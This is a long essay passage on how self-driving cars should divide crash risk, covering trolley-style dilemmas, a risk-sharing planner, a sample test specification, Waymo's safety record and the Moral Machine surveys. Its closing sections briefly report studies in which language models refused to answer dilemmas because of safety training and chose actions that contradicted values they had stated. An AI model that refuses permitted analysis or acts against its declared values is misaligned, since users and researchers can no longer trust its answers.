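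Public opinion seems to support saving more lives, although this is disputed. In their book on the subject, Paulo and Kirchmair cite a figure from Bigman and Gray that 81.6% of people still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer thinks the book may have reversed two figures from the study's supplement and that 81.6% actually chose equal treatment. But Bigman and Gray reported in their article that the number of lives was the only question in their first study on which equal treatment wasn't the most popular choice, so the disagreement may come from differences in wording between studies.

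Experts also waver on these dilemmas. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 people who develop or regulate automated vehicles or work in related fields, and varied the details of two dilemmas to see whether participants would change their minds. Thirteen kept their opinion in both dilemmas, 16 changed it in at least one, 11 became unsure and six avoided the question. Seventeen gave saving more lives as a reason. Some preferred to steer towards a single person because one person's movements are easier to predict than a group's. Most participants worked in Western countries, and the interviews weren't designed to measure how common each view is, but they show that a company can't expect its engineers to resolve these dilemmas by intuition.

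A car often can't count the people at risk. Davnall points out that the back rows of a crowd may be hidden, and Hölzer agrees that systems can't always tell how many people are present. A planner that adds up the risk to everyone it detects automatically gives more weight to larger groups, but its count is only as accurate as its sensors. Designers who don't want the number of people to matter have to change how the planner adds up risk.

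### Fault

Ten of the experts Milford and colleagues interviewed thought that obeying the rules of the road was paramount. Fault isn't on the German code's list of forbidden features, and it isn't a personal characteristic like age, so a designer could probably give less weight to a pedestrian who crosses against the signal.

The argument for considering fault is that people who follow the rules shouldn't be harmed to spare those who don't. A pedestrian who knows that a car will always swerve might also step out deliberately. But a car can detect that somebody has stepped into the road without detecting why, and the person may be careless or may be running from an attacker. Few legal systems would punish jaywalking with death, so fault is a better reason for not swerving into a bystander than for braking less hard for the person at fault. Goodall's helmet example raises the reverse problem,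 since the car would hit the rider who took more care by wearing a helmet.

### The trolley problem as a statistic

Most of these choices never look like dilemmas on the road. Goodall describes another Google patent in which a self-driving car has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, similar to Awad and colleagues' example of a car between a truck and a cyclist. The self-driving car moves slightly away from the truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. This shifts some crashes from truck drivers to people in small cars without the consent of either group.

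Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made this argument to engineers in 2019, comparing self-driving cars with bull bars, the metal frames that protect the front of a car but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. Nobody can tell which pedestrian a bull bar will kill, but regulators can count the deaths across all cars and decide whether to allow bull bars. The trolley problem similarly becomes a question about total deaths across all self-driving cars.

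The risk to each person can be small, as in this invented example. A fleet passes cyclists 100 million times. Moving a few inches away from them lowers a cyclist's risk of serious injury from 3 to 2 in 10 million per pass, but raises the risk for someone in the next lane from 1 to 1.5 in 10 million.

cyclists: 100 million × 1 in 10 million = 10 fewer serious injuries

people in the next lane: 100 million × 0.5 in 10 million = 5 more serious injuries

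Even if crash data established all four probabilities, the designer would still have to decide whether it is fair to injure five people who would otherwise have been unharmed. Keeping the car in the centre of its lane also divides the risk, so it doesn't avoid the question.

Risk can also be divided unfairly without anyone intending it. Goodall gives the example of a car that keeps a longer distance from vehicles that do unusually severe damage in a crash. These are mostly heavy, so the car would follow small, cheap cars more closely and hit them more often. If poorer people own most of those cars, the safety measure would shift risk onto them.

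Philosophers disagree about how much the original trolley cases help with such questions. Keeling argues that the cases are relevant even though they are rare and assume certain outcomes, because simple cases can reveal principles that also apply to complicated ones. Paulo and Kirchmair similarly defend them as a "laboratory of the mind", where realistic detail would obscure the moral issue. Himmelreich would rather start with mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, which arise constantly and involve trade-offs between safety and mobility.

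Hölzer, replying to Paulo and Kirchmair, points out that their approach doesn't address how much moral difference a probability makes or how to compare injuries of different severity. These omissions are serious because a planner deals almost entirely with such questions. He also points out that Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley, so even the standard cases don't provide a secure principle about redirecting harm. A trolley case can still persuade somebody that a victim's sex shouldn't count, but it can't show whether a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is worse than a 1 in 50 risk of a broken leg.

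### A planner that shares out risk

A team in Munich turned several of these principles into working software, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). At every time step, the planner generates many possible paths, calculates the risk that each poses to every road user, discards the unacceptable ones if it can, and takes the remaining path with the best score.

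The risk to a person at any moment is the expected harm, *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would cause. The planner gets *p* from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. *H* runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of a serious injury or worse. The planner estimates it from where the impact would be and how suddenly each party would change speed, which it calculates from their masses, their speeds and the angle between them. It uses separate formulas for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians, both fitted to crash reports from NHTSA's CRSS. A person's risk on a given path is the highest value of *p* × *H* along it.

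The harm scale ignores property damage and personal characteristics. It also treats a death and a serious injury alike because the team didn't want to decide which injuries are worse, but treating them as equal is also a decision about severity. A path with a small chance of killing someone can score the same as one with an equal chance of badly breaking someone's leg. CRSS omits unreported crashes, so the formulas probably also overestimate how often a given impact causes injury.

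The planner first applies a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it and staying behind them would not, the car stays behind. The car may exceed the limit only when no valid path remains, and it then ignores comfort and travel time and considers risk alone. Four principles determine the cost of that risk:

| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Lowest total risk (the "Bayes" principle) | The average risk across all road users |
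| Equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Priority for the worst-off ("maximin") | The greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely, reduced by a discount |
| Responsibility | A reduction in the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them |

The planner multiplies each of the first three by a weight, adds them up and subtracts the fourth, responsibility. Someone can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, drove something heavy and dangerous, or had other options, as with a driver who runs into the car in front. The reduction is always less than 100%, so the planner never completely ignores anyone.

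That safeguard can fail because the first principle averages risk across road users, while the published formula for responsibility uses a plain sum. With four road users, one of whom is 50% responsible, that person's risk would add a quarter of its value to the cost function and subtract half, so the planner could lower the total by endangering them. Averaging both terms avoids this.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, rural roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical version gave all the principles equal weight, the selfish version minimised only the automated car's own risk, and the standard version ignored risk.

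Both versions that considered risk were safer for everybody than the standard one. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the automated car faced similar risks under the ethical and selfish versions, but the ethical version was much safer for other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It moved some risk from them to the car, reducing their risk by more than it raised the car's. They still faced higher risks than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

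The simulated crashes broadly confirmed the pattern, but total harm to other road users was similar for the ethical and selfish versions. The team attributes the discrepancy to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. The results are good evidence that a planner can protect pedestrians while adding little risk to its passengers, at least by its own estimates. They can't show that equal weights are right, and the team thinks society should choose the weights.

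### When the weights change the action

The invented example below applies the planner's first two principles. A car with two passengers rounds a bend, and a cyclist is in its lane. The car can brake in its lane, or brake and steer into a guard rail. The table shows each person's risk of death, in deaths per thousand such events.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Cyclist | Average risk | Average difference |
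|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Brake and hit the rail | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If only the average counts, the car should brake in its lane, because the total is eight deaths instead of nine. If equality has the same weight as the average, the harm score is 6 for staying in the lane (2.67 + 3.33) and 3 for hitting the rail, so the car should hit the rail. It should do so whenever equality has more than a tenth of the average's weight. Neither set of weights uses personal characteristics or gives the occupants priority, so the EU rules appear to allow both.

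The same figures show a problem with the equality principle. A third path that gave all three people a risk of 6 would score 6 + 0 = 6, the same as braking in the lane, despite being much worse for both passengers and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A designer can avoid the problem by discarding any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available path before comparing the rest.

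Sometimes that step settles the matter. A child runs out in front of a car doing 20 mph on a city street, with an elderly man on the pavement. At that speed, the car can't steer around a child it is too close to stop for. If it swerves, it still hits the child, at a higher speed, and may hit the man as well. These figures are invented too:

| Risk of death | Child | Passenger | Man on the pavement |
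|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |

Braking is better for the child, the man and the passenger, so people should choose it whether they think the child matters ten times as much as the man, care only about the passenger, or blame the child for running out.

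## Writing the rule, testing it and watching it in service

Once designers have estimated the risks and chosen the weights, they have to write instructions that engineers can program and testers can check. The sample below covers five situations a car might meet on the dark country road or in a city. Its numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would need to replace them with measurements from its own vehicle. No clause uses anyone's age, sex or other personal features.

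### A sample specification

| Situation | What the car must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sight | Drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road that the sensors show to be clear. Drive 10 mph slower where and when animal strikes are most common. | Put a dark, deer-sized dummy at the end of the clear stretch. The car must stop before reaching it. |
| Likely collision | Brake at full grip and follow the lane. Brake less only for an animal no bigger than a deer, with a vehicle close behind. | The car must reach full braking within 0.5 seconds of the dummy coming into view, and keep all its wheels in the lane. |
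| Possible swerve | Steer only onto paved road that the sensors show to be clear for the whole manoeuvre. Use at most 80% of the lowest plausible grip. Swerve only if this at least halves the expected harm. | Make the road 15% more slippery than the software's lowest estimate. The car must still follow its planned path. With a vehicle in the next lane, it must not swerve. |
| Small animal | Stay in the lane. Brake only as hard as the traffic behind safely allows. | Mix raccoon-sized dummies with dummies of crawling children. The car must stay in its lane for every raccoon and brake fully for every child. |
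| After an impact | If the car may have hit a person, stop and stay still until the software or a remote worker has located that person. Otherwise brake, follow the lane and turn on the hazard lights. | Place a dummy under or against the car and block one sensor at a time. The car must not move. |

The speed clause probably does the most good, because a car that can stop in time doesn't have to choose what to hit. A car that starts braking 30 m from a deer at 56 mph hits it at about 28 mph, but from 45 mph it stops 4 m short. The software can find the highest speed the clause allows from this formula:

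clear distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration the road allows. With a delay of 0.5 seconds on a wet road, 40 m of clear road allows about 45 mph and 58 m allows 56 mph.

This doesn't help if a deer walks out of the trees halfway along the clear stretch, so the clause also calls for a lower speed in some places. Slowing down everywhere would cost too much. Driving ten miles at 45 mph instead of 55 takes an extra 2.4 minutes, worth about 54 cents to one passenger at the US Department of Transportation's 2015 value for travel time. A deer strike costs very roughly $11,000 in injuries and repairs. At one strike per 2.4 million miles, that is about 5 cents per ten miles. If deer were the only concern, slowing down would be worthwhile only where strikes were more than about ten times as common as average, as they may be on a wooded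 road at dusk in November.

The 80% limit on grip leaves a reserve in case the road is more slippery than the software estimates, but still allows a useful manoeuvre. By the ideal formulas, a car on a dry road at 56 mph could use 76% of its grip to brake and 25% to steer, which combine to 80% on the friction circle. It would have moved 2 m sideways by the time it reached an obstacle 30 m ahead, though it would need about another 2 m of clear road beside it to straighten up.

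The small-animal clause is dangerous if the software mistakes a crawling toddler for a raccoon, so its test includes both. The clause on impacts is a response to the Cruise collision in San Francisco. A full version would also list the exceptions, such as a stop on a railway crossing.

### A fixed rule or a planner

A designer could program all of this as fixed rules, or give a planner the risks and weights and let it minimise expected harm. Fixed rules are easier to predict and audit. Other drivers can learn that the car won't leave its lane, and an investigator can check a recording against the rule. However, a rule against all swerving would make the car hit a stopped vehicle even when the next lane is empty, and nobody can write a rule for every situation.

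A planner adapts better. For instance, it can account for a 20% chance that a dark shape is a moose without a special rule for possible animals. But its decisions may depend on tiny differences between estimates. In the invented deer example, the car swerves if it estimates the chance of a fatal swerve at 0.0021 and brakes if the estimate is 0.0023. No crash file or sensor is accurate enough to distinguish these numbers, so two identical cars could do opposite things a minute apart.

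The sample specification lets a planner choose to swerve only if swerving would at least halve the expected harm. In this example, the car would swerve only if the chance of a fatal swerve were below 0.001. Between 0.001 and 0.0022, it would brake even though it estimated that swerving was slightly safer. This rule gives up a little expected safety so that people can predict what the car will do.

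Engineers can make a planner auditable by having it record the paths it evaluated, the risk it assigned to each person and why it rejected each path. This is harder when one large learned model generates the path, since it may not produce separate, readable scores. Auditors then have to rely on other software's checks on the finished path and on how the car behaves in tests.

### Testing before release

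Companies do most of this testing in simulation because they can't crash real cars thousands of times to see whether a rule works. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests urgent manoeuvres, such as avoiding a driver who runs a red light. Waymo collects scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, from its own test driving and from experts who know the vehicle and the area. It then runs new software through them within several weeks.

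Many of the simulations use sensor data the team recorded on a test track, so they include some of the noise of real sensors. The team also repeats some scenarios on the track to check that the simulator predicts the car's behaviour correctly. The team tests sensor failures separately from these scenarios, but a company testing the sample specification would need to combine them, because a sensor is most likely to fail just after an impact.

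Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a *reference driver model* that computes how an attentive human driver would respond. The simulated driver is never impaired or distracted, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs so consistently. It can brake and steer. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), it reacts after a delay that depends on how surprising the situation is, then increases its braking steadily up to a maximum.

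In each scenario, the testers try the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result. This standard is demanding because a human driver has to choose without knowing how each option would end. Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model across each group of similar scenarios, such as conflicts with cyclists at intersections, but it doesn't have to match the model in every scenario. A group that mixed deer with parked cars could hide poor performance on deer, so animals need their own group.

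*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested Waymo's software and the NIEON model in reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. Both took the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous action.

| 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
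| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that Waymo's software had a lower risk of serious injury than the model in all 16 conflicts. But all four researchers were Waymo employees when they wrote the original version, and the company benefits if its software does well.

Testing on fatal crashes also favours any new driver, because somebody died in every original crash and the software could hardly do worse than the people it replaced. Fatal crashes can't show how often the software would cause harm in situations that human drivers handled safely, so testers also need data from near-crashes and ordinary driving.

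### When the reference driver is wrong

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on highways. It requires these systems to limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could, and describes two driver models that testers can use to decide which crashes were preventable. The models cover another vehicle cutting in, the vehicle ahead braking, and the vehicle ahead moving away to reveal a slower one.

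Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked the models against 38 near-crashes from a large US naturalistic study. In each one, another vehicle had abruptly cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers replaced the driver's braking in the recording with each model's response. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three events. The other braked much earlier and may have been too sensitive to small sideways movements.

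These events favour the human drivers, just as fatal crashes favour the software. Every driver in the sample had avoided a crash, so a model could at best match their record. The researchers had also left out distracted drivers and those who steered. The three crashes therefore don't show that the slower model is worse than an average driver. But its late braking is still a problem, because the model is supposed to represent a careful driver.

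The slower model waits until the other vehicle has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. A car travelling at 56 mph covers almost 29 m in those 1.15 seconds. If a manufacturer used this delay for a deer 30 m ahead, the reference driver would barely touch the brakes before impact. Any computer could match that, so the sample specification sets its own limit of half a second.

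Neither UN model includes steering, so neither can be used to decide whether a car should have swerved. NIEON includes steering, but a company that uses it as a standard should check separately that real people could perform the same swerve.

### What regulators require

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", nearly the same phrase as in the UN regulation. The Act contains no formula for such a driver, so whoever applies it has to decide whether a careful and competent driver would swerve around a moose. The phrase excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so the standard is higher than the average driver's, and a company whose cars beat the average crash rate in its city hasn't necessarily met it.

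US federal regulators rely more on what happens after cars are on the road. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. According to Waymo (2025), an amendment that took effect after 16 June 2025 brought the property-damage threshold for reporting closer to the one for human drivers.

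Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that researchers therefore can't calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Regulators could collect the missing mileage by adding one line to a form.

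None of these standards specifies how a car should respond to a deer. The EU rules on unavoidable risk come closest, but they leave the choice of manoeuvre to the manufacturer. A company still has to write and defend clauses like those in the sample.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes the largest set of field results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In an analysis that excludes freeways, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 183 instead of 1,024. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it found about 3 instead of 58.

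Waymo has an interest in these figures because it needs regulators and passengers to trust its cars. But it uses legally required crash reports and publishes its data, so other people can check the calculation. Its most debatable adjustment raises the figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it estimates nobody reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

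The results vary considerably between types of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |

The single-vehicle figure is encouraging for forced choices because it would include cars that swerved into poles and trees. Secondary crashes fell less, by 59%. Among secondary crashes in which an airbag deployed, there were 19 instead of 30, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Waymo's category probably includes cases where two other vehicles collide first, so it doesn't measure only how its cars behave after an impact.

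Teoh and colleagues' study for the insurer-funded IIHS gives some independent support, although it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is close to Waymo's own figure. Only 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated cars in the sample met the study's test of what a typical driver would report. Comparing all 736 with police reports of human drivers' crashes would have made the cars look far more dangerous than they are.

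Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, led two studies that used insurance claims instead of crash reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo describes both on its safety page. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, which covered about 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

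Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on what Waymo reports to regulators. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo, and three of the first study's six authors also wrote Waymo's own crash-rate papers. Swiss Re might also gain business by insuring robotaxis. Other insurers are more cautious. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

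All of these results come from cities. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Waymo says none of its cities has appreciable snow. The record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on those streets, but it provides almost no information about situations such as meeting a deer on a dark country road.

### The rule of three

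Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a particular kind of crash, and that the true rate of such crashes is p per mile. The chance of a clean record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this upper limit of 3/n the *rule of three*. The break-even risk of 1 in 10,000 for a deer came from this rule.

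The Swiss Re studies show why the limit matters. The first found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, but the true rate could still have been as high as one per 1.3 million miles. Waymo says on its safety page that its cars "completely eliminated" these claims in that study, but the larger study found a 92% reduction, so there must have been some claims.

Having no crashes of a given type is stronger evidence of safety when human drivers have them more often. Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment in 271.3 million miles, so their true rate is probably below one per 90 million miles. Human drivers would have had 54 such crashes over the same distance, or about one per 5 million miles, so Waymo's record is very strong evidence that its cars are safer.

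Deaths in crashes that begin with an animal strike happen about once per 16 billion miles, so a count of zero would be almost no evidence that a fleet is safe. Even a fleet 100 times as dangerous as human drivers would have an 18% chance of no such deaths over Waymo's distance. To show that its rate was below human drivers', a fleet would need to drive about 47 billion miles without one. Waymo's cars drove around 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace driving that far would take more than 200 years.

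Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough miles to test whether its cars reduce deaths overall. The same shortage of miles is a reason to be careful with the remark in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars "have never run off the road into trees". The absence of such crashes in the study's 50 million miles rules out a rate above about one per 17 million miles, but Americans die in crashes with fixed objects of every kind only about once per 413 million miles.

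An operator can learn faster from a log of every encounter with an animal. A fleet that drove 200 million miles a year on typical US roads might hit about 80 deer and would meet many more without hitting them. If the log included braking, lane position and the distance to the next vehicle, the operator could check whether the cars were following the clauses, long before anyone could count deaths.

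The rule of three also determines how many tests a swerve needs. For a deer, the limit based on the debris study was about one crash in 60 swerves. About 180 realistic runs without a crash would show that the rate is probably below that limit. To show that it is probably below a tenth of the limit, the company would need about 1,800 crash-free runs. A simulator can run that many in an afternoon, but the result is only useful if the simulated tyres, sensors and other drivers behave like real ones.

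### Robotaxis and pets

Pets have caused far more public argument than deer. In late 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District ran over KitKat, a cat who lived at a local market and was known to neighbours as the "mayor of 16th Street". He died that night. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a reposted Daily Mail story, gives Waymo's first explanation, that the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away after picking up passengers.

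In December, the New York Times published surveillance footage that showed a bystander crouching near the front of the car and trying to coax KitKat away from the tyre. The cat moved further underneath, and the car drove off. On 30 November, another Waymo car had hit a small unleashed dog in the city's Western Addition. Waymo confirmed the collision, and the dog's family later had it put down because of its injuries.

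Elon Musk, whose company Tesla competes with Waymo, brought up such deaths in October 2026 while promoting Tesla's robotaxi. He said in a livestreamed interview that "Waymos are like pet destroyers," though he allowed that Waymo might have improved. Days earlier, Popa (2026) had reported in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* that Musk had admitted Tesla's cars had a similar weakness. By 12 October, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026), he was promoting an update to detect animals in difficult conditions at night. He claimed that Tesla had solved the problem but gave no data.

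The available counts don't settle the dispute. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals to NHTSA, six of them with domestic animals. Tesla reported one, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor, but it had a much smaller fleet and ran most of its unsupervised cars in Austin. Some strikes on small animals may also go unreported because they fall below the new damage threshold. Human drivers rarely report hitting a cat, so nobody can say whether Waymo's cars kill more or fewer cats per mile than people do.

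The anger over KitKat is evidence that people care about cats, but it doesn't show how much danger to a person they would accept to save one, because saving KitKat required none. The car was stationary, and waiting another minute would have cost each passenger about 22 cents' worth of time, so even someone who values a cat very little should prefer to wait. People were also angry partly because many of them knew this particular cat, and because the footage seemed to contradict the explanation they were given. Their anger is therefore not a good reason to make cars swerve around cats.

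The case does reveal a gap in the sample specification, which covers what a car does while moving and after an impact but not how it sets off. It needs a sixth clause:

- If the car has detected a person or animal close to its wheels, it must not move off until the sensors have seen them leave or a remote worker has checked.

Testers could send a cat-sized dummy under a stationary car and require the car to stay still until the dummy came out. Most cars have no sensors underneath, so the software would need to keep a record of the animal after it went out of view. If a cat fell asleep under the car, the car might wait a long time, so a remote worker would need a way to ask somebody on the street for help.

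Better detection would prevent many of these deaths without anyone having to decide how much a cat's life should count. A car doing 25 mph on a dry road, with a half-second delay, can stop for a kitten that it detects 14 m away. But no sensor can detect a kitten through a parked van, and one that runs out 5 m ahead will still be too close for the car to stop in time. Better detection can also create new choices. If a car detects a grey kitten that it would otherwise have missed, and a motorcyclist is close behind, it has to decide how hard to brake.

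### Signs that a rule is going wrong

A specification can pass its tests and still contain mistakes that crash data will be slow to reveal. One warning sign is that every risk estimate in it comes from reported crashes. In *Characterising vulnerable road user evasive manoeuvring in real-world crashes*, Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano reviewed 522 recorded collisions between vehicles and people such as pedestrians and cyclists. These people appeared to see the collision coming in 63% of cases, and in 87% of those cases they tried to avoid it. Some avoid injury this way, and their collisions often go unreported. A model fitted only to police and hospital records will therefore overestimate the risk of injury from a gentle impact. A planner that used this model might brake too hard to avoid a slight touch at walking speed, and the car could be hit from behind.

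Reported animal strikes can mislead a team by making swerving look too safe. Reviewers can ask where each number's denominator came from and reject any comparison of manoeuvres without a denominator.

Another sign is that the team has applied data from human drivers to the car without checking that it fits. The car won't be drunk, but it may lose track of somebody it has just hit, which people rarely do. The team should treat each figure from human drivers as a first guess and replace it with measurements from the car. Even those measurements can go out of date, because new software may behave differently. Waymo's safety analysis combines all its software versions to get enough miles for statistical tests, so the average could hide a recent version that was worse at avoiding animals.

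The hardest mistakes to find are value judgments that look like engineering settings. Suppose an engineer programs the car not to brake for anything under 25 cm tall, because plastic bags keep causing false alarms. The change makes rides smoother and probably prevents some rear-end crashes. But the car will also run over most cats, and perhaps a child lying in the road, although nobody decided that this was acceptable. The penalty for a missed turn in Google's patent has the same problem.

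A company can guard against this by listing every setting that could change who gets hurt, with the reason for its value and the name of whoever approved it. When a setting changes, the team should rerun the tests for every clause it affects. In the 25 cm example, the crawling-child test would fail immediately, but the team would miss the effect on the cat unless someone had written a test for that too.

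## What the case shows about specifying values for AI systems

Many of the value judgments in a self-driving car's specification never appeared in a survey. The Moral Machine didn't cover how sure a car must be that a low shape is a raccoon rather than a toddler, or how long the car should wait for a cat to come out from under it. These questions come up only when someone studies what happens on the road. Designers of other AI systems have a similar problem, because these systems increasingly act on people's behalf in situations nobody described beforehand.

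The general claim is that answers to dilemmas with stated outcomes don't determine how a system should act when the outcomes are uncertain. In the invented deer example, the car should brake rather than swerve if:

harm of a death ÷ harm of a deer strike > fall in the chance of a strike ÷ rise in the chance of a death

Under the original probabilities, the right-hand side is 0.60 ÷ 0.019, or about 32. If crash records showed that a swerve had only a 0.002 chance of killing somebody, the right-hand side would be 0.60 ÷ 0.001, or 600. A designer who is told that a person matters more than a deer learns only that the left-hand side is greater than 1, which doesn't settle either case.

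A designer should therefore first find out which situations occur and what each action does in them, and then ask only for the value judgments that could still change the decision. Sometimes none are needed, as when the child ran into the city street and braking was better for everyone. In the deer example, the designer needs to know only whether a person's death is more or less than about 32 times as bad as a deer strike, or 600 times if the second, lower estimate of the swerve's risk is right. People may find that question stranger than a trolley problem, but a rough answer is enough unless it falls close to the threshold. Surveys can still rule out some considerations, such as a victim's sex, whatever the probabilities are.

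### Learning values by vote

The Moral Machine's creators wrote in 2020 that experts should make the rules, but three of them had already helped design a system that would decide by voters' preferences. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. The system learns a formula for each voter that scores any outcome by features such as the victims' number, age and species, and then combines these formulas into one. When a car has no technical way out of a dilemma and the law doesn't settle it, the car picks the outcome that the voters would consider least catastrophic.

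Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so the team had to show that the choice of rule wouldn't matter. In their model, an outcome's score varies randomly around a typical value. They proved that the outcome with the highest typical value is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats all options alike and never penalizes one for gaining support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions, so the car only has to compare a few scores.

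The difficulty is what the scores mean. In the model, the chance that people prefer outcome A to outcome B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. If people spare the younger of two characters 74.5% of the time, the scores differ by 0.66. If they spare a person rather than a cat 97.7% of the time, the scores differ by 2. The difference measures how predictably people choose and doesn't show how much more they value the person than the cat, so a planner can't multiply these scores by probabilities to get expected harm.

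Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a study of kidney allocation. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much. Their own system avoids this mistake when outcomes are certain, because it only has to pick the option with the highest score, but the outcomes are uncertain when a car brakes for a deer.

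Sylvester and Raff (2018), in *What About Applied Fairness?*, object that even a perfect solution to the trolley problem would need inputs that a car can't reliably supply, such as people's ages and their risk of dying. They add that the most likely cause of such a dilemma is a mechanical failure, which might stop the car from carrying out the solution. The Munich planner, developed later, does estimate the risk of serious injury, but its estimates are still uncertain.

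Other critics object to inferring what a car should do from what people prefer. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad had said that the original experiment was meant to be purely descriptive. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarizes Hubert Etienne's argument that adding up uninformed beliefs doesn't produce "common reasoned knowledge". Etienne also objects that people settle ethical questions by reasoning and debate, not by voting on whom to hit in a car crash. Societies do vote on many moral questions, but usually on general rules and after some public debate, whereas visitors to the experiment judged 13 drawings of specific cases without such debate.

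### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers have also tested large language models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models match human preferences more closely. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size closes about the same proportion of the remaining gap.

A closer match to the human answers isn't necessarily an improvement. Those answers include a preference for executives over homeless people, which many of the same visitors abandoned when they could ask for equal treatment. Larger models may also have learned more from published accounts of the survey. And a model could reproduce every human answer without any information about whether a swerve at 56 mph is likely to kill somebody.

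In early tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), models often refused to answer the dilemmas because of their safety training. Refusing is reasonable on a questionnaire about whom to kill, but it isn't an option in a moving car, where doing nothing is also a choice. Refusals also make it harder to compare models with people. A study that counts only definite answers has the same weakness as a survey with no option to treat people equally.

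### What models say and what they choose

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in answer to general questions with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) uses a similar pair of tasks. In one of its examples, about health in Nigeria, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini disagreed with "social power" as a value when asked directly, then selected an action that expressed it.

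*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) measured the gap between stated and acted-on values in two models current at the time. The researchers asked each model to rank a list of values, then inferred a second ranking from the actions it chose in a set of risky dilemmas.

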